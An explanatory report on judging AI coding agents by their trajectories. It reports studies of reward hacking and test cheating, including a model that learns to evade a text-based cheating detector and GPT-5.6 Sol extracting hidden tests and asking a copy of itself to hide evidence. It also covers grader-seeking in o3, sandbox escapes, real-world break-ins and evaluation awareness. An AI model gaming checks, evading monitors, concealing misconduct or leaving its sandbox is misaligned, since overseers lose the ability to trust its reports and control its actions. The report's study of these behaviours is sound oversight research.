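A good score for each step doesn't guarantee a good patch. *SWE-Shepherd* (2026) used a process reward model to choose an agent's actions on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. The agent, based on GPT-5 mini, solved 57% of the tasks without the reward model and 51% with it. It took fewer steps with the reward model (12.2 instead of 15.2), but the average cost per task rose from 2.9 to 5.3 cents. With 100 tasks, the six-point drop could be chance, but there is no sign that the reward model helped the agent solve more tasks. The experiment used the reward model only to guide an agent, so it doesn't show what training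 on its scores would do.

*Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) gives process a more limited role. The agent compares its own attempts at a task only when they have the same test result, and limits on the reward ensure that a failing attempt never outranks a passing one, however good its steps. Run D, which passed by copying its fix from the project's history, would therefore still outrank every attempt that failed without cheating.

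### When the agent learns what is scored

Using a score to choose demonstrations doesn't change the runs being scored. But reinforcement learning trains the agent to raise its score, and doing better work may not be the easiest way to do that. AgentLens counts re-reading an edited file with the scaffold's own tool as verification. An agent rewarded for its AgentLens coherence score could learn to re-read every file it edits and never run a test.

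*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) reports a similar case outside coding, in which a model explained decisions by citing the features behind them. Training with an exact check of the explanations raised its score on new cases from 0.73 to 0.87. A weaker check tested only whether the cited features were enough to settle the decision, and the model learned to pad its explanations, in one case citing eight features when only three mattered. Rewarding only the outcome avoided the padding but taught the model almost nothing, because 137 of 150 training steps gave no signal.

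Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, tested what happens to cheating detectors when their scores become part of the reward. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B on competitive programming problems with visible tests that it couldn't edit. The prompt said that recognising the example inputs and printing the expected outputs would count as success. The reward was

$$R - \lambda\psi$$

where $R$ is 1 if the visible tests pass and 0 otherwise, $\psi$ is the detector's suspicion from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Without a penalty, 85% of the model's passes were cheats.

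One detector reads the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes each token. Another looks only at the words in the finished code. A third uses features of the code, such as whether the expected outputs appear in it. With $\lambda = 10$, the results on new problems later in training (steps 140–240) were:

| Detector used as the penalty | Share of passes that were cheats | Honest passes, as a share of attempts | Detector's AUROC on the model's own passing runs |
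|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.5% | 24.5% | 0.89 |
| Words | 19.8% | 14.6% | 0.14 |
| Code features | 1.2% | 33.3% | 0.98 |

The word-based detector started with an AUROC of 0.96. By the end of training, it ranked most cheats as less suspicious than honest solutions, and 46% of the passing solutions to the training problems were cheats. Most of the original cheating solutions had described the shortcut in a comment, and the model had largely stopped writing these comments. Most of the evasion occurred in a few training runs, so its average size is uncertain.

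The detector based on code features also uses only the finished text, but the model didn't evade it. Whether a detector uses text or activations may therefore matter less than how easily the model can change the features being detected. The model can easily delete a comment, but a program that prints memorised answers usually has to contain them.

A good detector also needs a strong enough penalty. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the activation detector gave cheating passes an average suspicion of 0.88, which left them a reward of $1 - 0.5 \times 0.88 = 0.56$. Failed attempts got about −0.08, so cheating still paid, and 81% of passes were cheats. (This version included some problems with wrong tests, which an honest solution couldn't pass.)

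False alarms can also distort training. Another penalty, based on the model's internal state after a question about its honesty, often penalised honest solutions. By step 360, models trained with it left the solution file empty in 90% of attempts, compared with about 20% under an activation penalty. Refitting the detector on more complete labels prevented this collapse.

Activations may not stay reliable under longer training or in stronger models. Jiang and colleagues cite earlier work in which models learned to evade monitors of their internal states. Their own runs were short and used a prompt that invited cheating. With a neutral prompt, the model took shortcuts in only 0.9% of attempts. Training can also make written reasoning unreliable. OpenAI found in 2025 that penalising a model for stating bad intentions can teach it to hide them.

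### Siding with the grader

Training may also lead a model to seek its grader's approval. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for this in four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. A model that seeks its grader's approval and one that tries to help its users behave the same way when the grader rewards what users want, so the researchers made the grader's preferences conflict with the users'.

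To test honesty, they trained two copies each of the earliest and latest versions on thousands of invented documents. One copy's documents said that the grader rewards finishing the task by any means, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. The other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, and could finish its coding task only by breaking that promise.

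| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points. It also grew in a second test, where the model could falsify regulatory reports. The researchers then tested all four versions on harmless choices of coding style, and across 14 evaluations the later versions followed the grader more on average, but the increase was smaller and less certain on some evaluations, including a set of ordinary programming exercises. The researchers checked several other explanations, including that later versions had absorbed the documents better, and found that none accounted for the results.

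The study concerns reinforcement learning in general, so it doesn't show that rewarding steps has this effect. But scoring an agent's steps is also a form of grading, and if the agent runs tests because it believes someone is counting them, its good habits are weaker evidence of what it will do when nobody scores its steps.

### Holding some measures back

Detecting this kind of problem takes evidence from outside the training run's records, because those records contain no information about correctness beyond the grader's verdicts. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues mathematically that even a complete record, with every response, reward and gradient, doesn't help detect cheats that the grader accepts.

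Jiang and colleagues' experiment shows how useful a separate detector can be. The model learned to evade the word-based detector used in training, but an activation detector that played no part in that training flagged 96% of the resulting cheats. A detector that looked for copied test values caught 89%. If the team had also relied on the word-based detector for evaluation, it would have seen suspicion fall even as cheating returned.

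A team that trains on a process measure should therefore keep at least one other measure, based on different evidence, for evaluation only. If training penalises blind retries, a second count of blind retries will add little. New tests written to refute the patches, or reviews by maintainers, would be more informative. If the team then keeps adjusting the training until the held-back measure improves, that measure also becomes a target, and the team will need another.

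## What can the steps tell someone deciding whether to deploy an agent?

Suppose two agents each pass 80% of a team's test tasks. When the first fails, it stops and reports that it couldn't find the bug. The second submits a broken patch and reports that everything works. Despite their equal pass rates, the second agent will make much more work for the team, because someone has to discover each failure.

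Trajectories can help with this and with other questions that a pass rate leaves open:

| Question | What to look for in the log | What the log may not settle |
|---|---|---|
| Does the agent check its work? | Tests run after the last edit | Whether those tests would have caught a fault |
| Does it stay within its permissions? | The files, accounts and network addresses it used | Whether it understood that they were off limits |
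| Does it report truthfully? | Differences between its final message and what happened | Whether a false statement was deliberate |
| Does it recover from errors? | What it did after a failed command or test | Whether it understood the error or guessed well |

How much each answer matters depends on the job. If an agent writes patches in a disposable copy of a project and a person reviews each patch, a skipped test takes up some of the reviewer's time. But if the agent maintains servers overnight, its final message may be all that anyone reads in the morning.

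Rare harm, like rare cheating, takes many logs to rule out. If an agent does something harmful in 1% of its runs, a team would have to read 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful one. If the team reads 50 runs and finds no harm, it can rule out only rates above about 6% with 95% confidence.

### When another attempt is expensive

The harm from guessing depends on what a wrong guess does. Suppose that each of an agent's guesses has a chance $p$ of solving the task, and that each wrong guess has a chance $d$ of doing something nobody can undo, such as deleting data. If the agent keeps guessing until it succeeds, the chance that it does some damage along the way is

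$$\frac{(1-p)\,d}{p + (1-p)\,d}$$

If $d$, the chance that a wrong attempt does damage, is 2%, an agent that guesses right a third of the time does damage on 3.8% of tasks. An agent that reads the error first, and so gets it right 90% of the time, does damage on 0.2%. Over 100 tasks, the chance of damage at least once is 98% for the first agent and 20% for the second. Both could have a perfect pass rate, because each reaches a working solution in the end.

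The same habit is expensive when tests are slow. The guesser makes two wrong attempts per task on average, so if each test run takes an hour, it wastes two hours per task, compared with about seven minutes for the careful agent. (Real guesses aren't independent, since an agent can learn something from each failure, so these invented numbers are probably too harsh on the guesser.)

A count of an agent's retries doesn't show which commands it retried, so a deployer should look at both.

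An agent has already caused real damage during testing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately left internet access on, and the usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

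That is 21% of runs, with a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 35%. Given the task and the missing safeguards, we shouldn't expect a similar rate from an agent fixing ordinary bugs. But a table of which runs retrieved the data would not have shown these actions.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR's June 2026 evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol is the clearest case of trajectories changing what a capability score means. METR summarises an agent's ability as a 50% time horizon, which is how long people would need for tasks that the agent completes half the time, not how long the agent can keep running (eWeek, *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules*, 2026). The test uses over 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day (Transformer, *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*).

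METR estimates the horizon by fitting a curve of this general form to the results:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $h$ is the time horizon, and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$, the agent succeeds half the time, which few teams would find acceptable at work. If $\beta$ were 1, an agent with a horizon of 11.3 hours would succeed 80% of the time on tasks of 2.8 hours and 95% on tasks of 36 minutes.

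Sol cheated more often than any other public model that METR had tested with the same scaffold. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using strategies that the task disallows as cheating. In one example, Sol's intermediate submissions included code that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer.

The time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR counted these attempts:

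| Cheating attempts counted as | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Nothing (left out of the data) | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | More than 270 hours | – |

For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at eight-hour tasks. It solves four honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 80% if cheating counts as success and 67% if the cheating attempts are left out. Based on these tasks alone, its horizon would be less than eight hours by METR's usual method, which counts cheating as failure, and more than eight hours by either of the others.

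METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Counting cheating as failure assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, but Cursor's results on SWE-Bench Pro suggest that models often could have. Counting it as success gives credit for work the model didn't do and puts the estimate far beyond the range where METR trusts its tasks.

Leaving out the attempts where a model cheated could make it look too good, because it may cheat most on the tasks it can't solve. It also left METR with no data on several long tasks that would have been especially informative. The resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, or about five and a half years of full-time work.

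METR instead relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and the long-term trend in AI capabilities. It judged from these that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art on software and research tasks and would not enable fully automated AI research.

Grading by results alone would have given METR an estimate of more than 270 hours with no warning about its reliability. The trajectories provided that warning, though not a better estimate. They also revealed behaviour that matters for deployment. METR lists cheating and concealing misbehaviour among the model's overt undesirable tendencies, and incidents OpenAI reported included attempts to get another copy of the model to hide evidence. A team using such a model should check the model's reports against the log.

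It is harder to say how often the model would cheat in that team's own work. METR believes the prompts in the scaffold and the exact wording of a task can affect the rate. An ordinary bug report also has no hidden answer to extract, and the nearest equivalent might be weakening a test to make it pass.

METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had caught and reported these problems, because this suggests that OpenAI would also notice worse ones. METR would be more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they might have learned to avoid detection. Later results, such as Scale AI's finding of no violations by GPT-6 Astra on SWE-Bench Pro, are therefore harder to interpret, because both an honest model and a very evasive one would produce a clean log.

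The evaluation was also not fully independent. METR worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post. METR says this review did not change its conclusions, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on private information.

### What developers publish before release

Developers have many more trajectories than outside testers, and some publish summaries of them when they release a model. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026, in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit which files, tools and networks an agent can reach. The model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5, according to *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting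 and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026).

The fall from 39% is large enough to matter to anyone still using Mythos 5. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is not a reason to choose one model over the other, because Anthropic would need about 120,000 scenarios per model to distinguish those rates reliably.

*Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes how Anthropic runs this kind of test. Siren gives an agent a routine task, a sandbox with a hole in it, and something outside that would help finish the task. Recent Claude models reach outside in a fifth to a third of cases, but they go on to misbehave far less often than earlier models did. The 3.1% therefore seems to count only what the model did with things it found outside, and a team shouldn't read it as the rate at which the model leaves its sandbox.

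Every Siren scenario contains a temptation, so these rates are a poor guide to how often an agent would leave a well-built sandbox in ordinary work. They are more useful for comparing models and testing precautions. O'Rahilly and Kaviani tried three: describing the sandbox and its rules to the agent, checking its actions automatically before they run, and giving it a way to report holes. The first takes a deployer almost no effort. Simple measures like these cut the rate at which models reached outside the sandbox by up to 96%, which would lower a rate of one in three to about one in 75.

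Most customers will use Claude Fable 5.2, which is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2 but with stronger safeguards for cybersecurity and biology (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The sandbox results for Mythos should be a reasonable guide to Fable, unless those safeguards interrupt the work.

Anthropic also reports, in its release document for the earlier Mythos 5.1, that certain unwanted actions occurred in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. It says the model took these actions to finish the user's task rather than to pursue a goal of its own. A completion is one response from the model, and an agent may produce dozens in a single run. If a run has 50 completions and two or more unwanted actions rarely occur in the same run, a rate just under 0.01% per completion could mean that nearly 0.5% of runs include an unwanted action.

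According to the same document, Mythos 5.1 was less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. That would be a serious weakness in an agent that reports to customers, and it would not show up in a pass rate on coding tasks.

Developers can also miss things in their own logs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search for cases where Claude models had broken into real systems during security tests. In July, an AI-assisted scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents. In August, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, Anthropic found a set that the scan had overlooked, which contained a fourth incident from January.

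It then searched about 481 million transcripts. A first stage flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) with signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. This search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. That is good evidence about break-ins over the internet, but the first stage was not designed to catch other kinds of misconduct, such as a false report about a test.

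### Checking each new version

The decision to deploy comes up again whenever the model, scaffold or instructions change. Developers normally guard against faults in new software with regression tests, which check that what used to work still does. But a scaffold can work correctly as software while the agent inside it gets worse.

*Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (2026) found that several releases of Qwen Code CLI, a command-line coding agent, passed every check but made the agent less effective or more expensive. Some of these regressions involved changes to how the scaffold manages the agent's context. The project had more than 300 tests, but none ran the agent on representative coding tasks or set limits on its tokens and tool calls. The researchers do not claim that these missing tests were the only cause.

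Testing the agent itself is expensive, since a full run of SWE-bench Verified means 500 attempts. Ayyad and colleagues tried to find a small set of tasks that would give nearly the same pass rate as the full set. Their best method works like this:

1. Group the tasks by how many times earlier versions of the agent passed them.
2. Remove words from the old trajectories that reveal the result, such as "passed", and names that identify the project.
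3. Convert each trajectory into a list of numbers, an embedding, so that similar behaviour gives similar numbers.
4. In each group, choose the tasks whose trajectories are closest to the group's average.

They tested this on 31,779 trajectories from 58 runs, always choosing tasks from earlier runs and predicting the results of later ones. With a tenth of the tasks, the median error stayed below five percentage points and token use fell by about 90%, from 3.44 billion to 345 million.

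Most of that accuracy comes from the old test results, not from the steps. In the comparison where only the model and its settings changed, a random tenth of the tasks gave a typical error of 7.3 points. Grouping the tasks by past passes and choosing randomly within each group reduced it to 5.0. Using the trajectories reduced the average error by a further 3–11% across the experiments, which would be about half a point at most if the error started at 5.0.

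The trajectory method improved more on an unlucky random choice of tasks (the worst 5%), cutting the largest error by 38–46%. This matters to a team that will choose its tasks once and use them for months.

With an error of almost five points, the subset would still miss many real regressions. If a new version's pass rate drops from 70% to 67%, a subset this small could easily show an improvement. The method also picks the most typical tasks, so it is poorly suited to finding rare misconduct, which may only appear on unusual ones. A team could use the subset to track the pass rate and keep a separate collection of difficult situations, such as Siren's, to look for misconduct.

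Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues (2026) use trajectories more directly in AgentLens, a benchmark with the same name as the scoring system described earlier. They work at Explyt, which makes a coding agent, and built the benchmark partly to find faults in that agent. The benchmark's 16 scenarios are based on interviews with programmers and on anonymised use of the product. A language model plays the user twice in each scenario, once in a neutral mood and once in a bad one, which gives 32 runs per agent.

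Other language models then grade each run on its end result, its compliance with instructions, its use of tools, how pleasant it was to work with, and "pitfalls" such as loops or missing checks. Each grade comes with a written review that points to places in the log. The overall score is the plain average of these five grades and the share of runs that passed fixed checks, such as tests. This average can hide a choice that a deployer ought to make, as the results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two scaffolds show:

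| Scaffold | Fixed checks | End result | Instructions | Pitfalls | Pleasantness | Tools | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explyt's agent | 81.2 | 66 | 62 | 56 | 73 | 83 | 70.2 |
| Claude Code | 90.6 | 80 | 62 | 55 | 75 | 58 | 70.1 |

The overall scores are practically equal, but Claude Code finished more of the work and Explyt's agent used its tools better. (The gap in the fixed checks is only three runs, 29 against 26.)

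The benchmark runs every night on the current version of Explyt's agent, and a judge compares the results with those of an earlier "anchor" run. In one weekly test, two tool calls running at the same time interfered with each other and crashed the agent. The crash was barely visible in the final answer, but the judge identified the exact error in its review. The judge also rated the version that crashed better than the other in four of the five areas compared, so a score alone might have looked like an improvement.

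The reviews also helped explain why Kimi K2.6 came last of 17 systems, with a score of 28.1. Of the 21 reviews of its tool use, 20 described malformed tool calls, which Podivilov and colleagues trace to a fault at the company serving the model. A deployer might get much better results from the same model through another provider.

A single failed run on one scenario is weak evidence about an agent. When Podivilov and colleagues ran the same agent five times, 16 of the 32 combinations of scenario and user passed in some runs and failed in others, although the overall score barely moved (its standard deviation was 0.94 points). The result can also depend on which model is the judge. When GPT-5.5 and Sonnet 4.6 each judged the same runs by both models, they picked different winners in 23% of comparisons, and in most of those disagreements each favoured its own model family. Podivilov and colleagues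 have only informally compared the judges' verdicts with people's.

### Behaviour in tests and in use

All of this evidence comes from watching agents, mostly in tests, and the agents may know they are being watched. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reports that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. An agent can consider this possibility without believing it, and may behave as usual even if it does believe it.

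A second figure relates more closely to behaviour. Anthropic's researchers used interpretability tools, which read a model's internal states, to look for signs that Mythos 5.2 treated a situation as a test and that this influenced a real choice. They found such signs in 43% of the transcripts from its automated behaviour audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. The blogger cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

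Without that estimate, a low rate of misconduct is hard to interpret. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 3.1% of test scenarios, but never when it suspects a test. Its rate in the remaining scenarios is $3.1/0.57 \approx 5.4\%$ if it suspects a test in 43% of scenarios, and $3.1/0.04 \approx 78\%$ if it suspects one in 96%. Nothing suggests that Mythos 5.2 is close to this extreme, but the test result alone couldn't rule it out.

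Suspecting a test doesn't always make an agent more careful. In the four break-ins that Anthropic investigated, Claude's instructions stated that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the real internet. An agent that mistakes a real system for an exercise may do things it would otherwise refuse to do. Deployers therefore have reason to tell the agent plainly what is real, and to block dangerous actions whatever it believes.

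Agents working together can also do things that an agent tested alone has no chance to do. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence.

A team that plans to run many agents together therefore can't rely only on trajectories from agents tested alone. It would need to test the whole group and read the messages between agents as part of the log.

The most relevant trajectories for a deployer come from its own projects. A team could start the agent on real tasks with read-only access or a disposable copy of the project, compare the agent's reports with the logs, and extend its permissions as clean runs accumulate. The agent may behave better while its access is limited, so the team should keep sampling the logs after expanding access.

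## What goes wrong when one automated score approves code?

Sahoo and colleagues warn that a run with a high AgentLens score can still end in an incorrect or insecure patch, so they offer the score as a supplement to functional tests, security review and human judgement. The same warning applies to any single check, including an AI reviewer that reads the patch itself.

### How many bad patches get through

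Suppose 100 patches pass their tests and 50 are fit to merge. (METR's maintainers would have rejected a similar share.) A check that correctly judges 72% of the good patches and 72% of the bad ones approves 36 good patches and 14 bad ones, so 28% of its approvals are bad.

This share depends on how many patches were bad to begin with. If $b$ is the share of bad patches and $a$ is the check's accuracy on both kinds, then

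$$\text{bad share of approvals} = \frac{b(1-a)}{b(1-a) + (1-b)a}$$

If 10 of every 100 patches were bad, rather than 50, only 4% of approved patches would be bad. But the check would reject 25 good patches to stop 7 bad ones, so a team might reasonably switch it off.

The 72% comes from AgentLens, whose combined score sorted runs into passes and failures with that accuracy. Calling every run a pass would have been right 63% of the time. In the example, every patch has already passed, so the check has to find the bad ones among the passes. Sahoo and colleagues did not measure how well their score does this, and its accuracy could be much lower.

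Adding a second check of the same accuracy helps only if the two checks go wrong on different patches. If their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, the chance that both approve a bad patch is

$$0.28^2 + \rho \times 0.28 \times 0.72$$

| Checks required | Good patches approved | Bad patches approved | Bad share of approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 36 | 14 | 28% |
| Two, with independent errors | 26 | 4 | 13% |
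| Two, with a correlation of 0.5 | 31 | 9 | 22% |
| Two, with identical errors | 36 | 14 | 28% |

Two independent checks stop 10 more bad patches than one check, but they also reject 10 good ones. Two identical checks cost twice as much as one and approve the same patches.

### How often AI reviewers are wrong

Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured the errors of real AI reviewers in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* They gave three Claude models 90 patches that agents had written for Django, all of which passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified. Using the stricter SWE-ABS tests and a later check of every label, they counted 55 as wrong and 35 as correct. Each reviewer could read the issue, explore the project, run commands and write its own tests, but it had no internet access and could not see the tests used to label the patches.

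The models have an effort setting, which controls how much work they do before answering. These are five of the nine combinations:

| Reviewer and effort | Wrong patches accepted | Correct patches rejected | Average cost per review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5, low | 37 of 55 (67%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 4.4 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 26 of 55 (47%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 9.5 cents |
| Claude Opus 5.5, high | 25 of 55 (45%) | 2 of 35 (6%) | 12.0 cents |
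| Claude Sonnet 5.5, high | 27 of 55 (49%) | 3 of 35 (9%) | 4.7 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5, high | 28 of 55 (51%) | 4 of 35 (11%) | 0.8 cents |

These reviewers rarely reject good work, but they accept about half of the bad work even at high effort. Given 100 patches, half of them wrong, Opus at medium effort would approve 47 good ones and 24 bad ones, so a third of its approvals would be bad. In the SWE-ABS results for Django, about one passing patch in six is wrong. At that rate, the same reviewer would still be useful, reducing the share of wrong patches from 17% overall to 9% of those it approves.

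The 47% probably overstates the reviewer's error rate. When Opus examined the 55 wrong patches, it judged that the issue clearly required the tested behaviour in only 6 cases and did not require it in 32, so some approvals counted as mistakes may have been reasonable. The labels are also uncertain, since Shen and colleagues changed 11 of the 90 after collecting the reviews. Under the original labels, Opus at medium effort accepted 55% of the wrong patches and rejected 13% of the correct ones. The lead author's company makes a tool that requires AI review before every push, though the conclusion that no setting is a strong gate does not favour that product.

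*What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) found the opposite pattern on benchmark programs. Six language-model reviewers wrongly accepted programs only about 1% of the time, but they rejected 10.6% of correct ones. That rejection rate rose to 16.0% when the prompt also asked for an explanation and a fix. Faults are probably harder to find in patches that have passed a project's tests than in a benchmark's incorrect programs. To find out how good its reviewer is, a team would have to test it on the team's own patches, including some that later turned out to be faulty.

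### When the author and the reviewer make the same mistake

Having the same model review a patch twice may add very little. Shen and colleagues ran Opus again at high effort on 20 of the patches, and it gave the same verdict every time, though with only 20 repeats the true rate of changed verdicts could be as high as 16%. They also found two wrong patches that a fault in their software had dropped from the sample. All three models reviewed both patches at all three effort settings and accepted them in all 18 reviews.

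*The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) offers an explanation. An author and a reviewer from the same model family share much of their training, and without a separate specification, both have to reason from the code. The chance that both miss a fault is then close to the chance that one of them does.

Suppose the bug report about the page count doesn't mention empty lists. The agent fixing it assumes that an empty list has no pages, but the project's templates require at least one. A reviewer model from the same family may make the same assumption and never check the templates. A test that displays an empty list would expose the mistake, whichever model ran it.

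Opus's memory of official fixes could be another common source of error. For 38 of 67 issues, Opus reproduced every changed line of the official fix that wasn't already in the issue, working from the issue's text alone. It accepted 34 of 48 wrong patches in reviews that seemed to depend on such memory, and 54 of 117 in the others. The difference may only mean that the remembered issues had harder patches. The comparison is also tentative because other instances of Opus decided which reviews depended on memory.

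A second review can catch more errors if a different model does it. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) compared two reviews by the model that wrote the work with one review by that model and one by another. The mixed pair found 56.7% of the errors and the matching pair found 42.7%, though the different models' findings still overlapped more than independent reviewers' would have. When code got only one review, the model that wrote it did slightly better than another model (an F1 of 40.7% against 37.2%), perhaps because it understood the code better.

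The outsider also has to be good enough. In *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (2026), a reviewer could turn a failing draft into a passing one, or the reverse:

| Author | Reviewer | Failing drafts fixed | Passing drafts broken | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 26 | 5 | +21 |
| GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.5 | 21 | 6 | +15 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 | 3 | 13 | −10 |

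Opus was the stronger programmer here, and its drafts were worse after GPT-5.5 reviewed them. A reviewer that could only approve or reject drafts wouldn't have broken any code, but it would presumably have rejected some of those 13 good drafts.

In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, the developer paddo (2026) reports on five weeks of logs from everyday work. A model from another company did 51 reviews of changes that Claude had already reviewed, and 29 of those reviews found a serious bug. One was a refund that the software counted twice after a payment timed out. The numbers are rough, as paddo admits, because a single large change accounts for 12 of the 29 and some of the code changed between the two reviews. Paddo also didn't compare these results with a second review by Claude, so we don't know how many of the bugs any second review would have found.

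A model might also prefer its own code, which is a separate problem from missing the same faults. In *Style, Not Self*, Barkhordar and Thapa (2026) asked models to choose the better of two unlabelled solutions to short Python problems, and compared each model's choices with those of other judges on the same pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured its own solutions, which was the only clear self-preference in the study. The preference disappeared after a program removed comments and type annotations, renamed local variables and standardised the formatting, and a team could remove it the same way. Reformatting the code would not help if the author and reviewer had both misunderstood the issue.

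### What a pass mark hides

A score that approves code usually combines several qualities, and a pass mark turns the result into a yes or no. Suppose one patch gets 95 for correctness, 95 for readability and 30 for security, while another gets 70 for each. Their averages are 73 and 70. With a pass mark of 72, only the patch with the security hole is approved, though someone who saw all six scores would probably have chosen differently.

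One remedy is to set a minimum for each quality, so that a good result on one can't make up for a bad result on another. FrontierCode's blocking criteria work like this. However, each added requirement can also reject good work. If five checks each wrongly reject 6% of good patches and their errors are independent, together they reject about 27% of good patches.

Information can also be lost between a check and the merge. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026), the technical lead at Bashi AI, audited 786 changes at the company, a London startup whose software helps credit funds assess borrowers. On 1 October, a script that merged changes read a combined status instead of the result of the one required test. It treated the tests as passed and merged four changes. Three had already failed the test, and no test run had started for the fourth. The company's change log recorded all four as passing.

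In another case, one of Bashi's engineers approved two changes on the condition that someone first fix a wrong figure that would otherwise pass as valid. GitHub, which hosts the company's code, counts a conditional approval as a full one, so both changes were merged without the fix. Manji now recommends that reviewers formally request changes instead of approving with a condition.

### Trying until something passes

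A score also becomes less reliable when a team uses it to pick winners. Suppose a patch's score $s$ is its true quality $q$ plus a random error, with everything measured from the average. If both follow a normal distribution, with variances $\sigma_q^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$, then the average quality of patches with a given score is

$$E[q \mid s] = \frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_q^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, s$$

If the errors in the score vary as much as the quality of the patches does, patches that score 20 points above average are on average only 10 points better than average, and the other 10 points are error. An agent that writes many patches and submits the one with the highest score will therefore tend to submit one whose score is too high.

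Retrying has a similar effect. Suppose an agent can't solve a task and keeps submitting different bad patches to the 72% check from the earlier example. Each has a 28% chance of approval, so the chance that at least one of the first five gets through is

$$1 - 0.72^5 \approx 81\%$$

The problem can arise even if the agent isn't trying to fool the check and wasn't trained against the score, though such training can make it worse. The 81% figure is pessimistic because real attempts are rarely independent and a reviewer's comments often help the agent fix the code.

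Review loops can still run long. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) mentions a change to Anthropic's own coding agent that went through more than fifty rounds of review in one night. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink. Three tries would still give the hopeless agent in the example a 63% chance of passing, so it would also help to run a final check that the agent hasn't been able to tailor its work to.

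### Who made the decision?

If a patch destroys a customer's data, someone has to explain why the team accepted it, deal with the damage and change the process. Even a highly accurate score can't do any of this, so a person has to be responsible for the decision to rely on it.

Many teams haven't settled who that person is. *Nearly half of surveyed engineers and leaders* (Kerner, 2026) reports on a survey by the publisher LeadDev, which asked 377 engineers and engineering leaders who is accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and an automated system merges it. Of those surveyed, 48% named the person who requested the code, and 14% named the person who approved it.

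In the same survey, 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review code that those agents wrote, but 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before it goes in. The survey's sponsor, CodeRabbit, sells AI code review and could benefit from concern about agents reviewing their own code.

That manual review may not be very thorough. When reviewing AI-written code, 58% of respondents understand its intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that it runs and passes the tests. Three-quarters always or usually have a person verify what an AI reviewer flags, which catches false alarms but not faults the AI didn't flag.

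At Bashi AI, the records couldn't show whether a person had decided to approve a change. The company was preparing for an audit against SOC 2, a standard that covers how companies control changes to their systems. Bashi AI required every pull request (a proposed change to the code) to have a passing test and an approval from someone other than its author. Excluding routine updates by a bot, all 263 changes merged into the main version of the code from 3 to 16 October met both conditions.

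For 71 of those 263 changes (27%), the only valid approval was one that an agent had submitted from Manji's account. GitHub recorded these approvals just as it would have if Manji had reviewed the code personally. Of the 71 changes, 57 also carried marks showing that an agent had helped write them. By the end of the study, 43 of the 71 had reached production, the live version of Bashi's own product.

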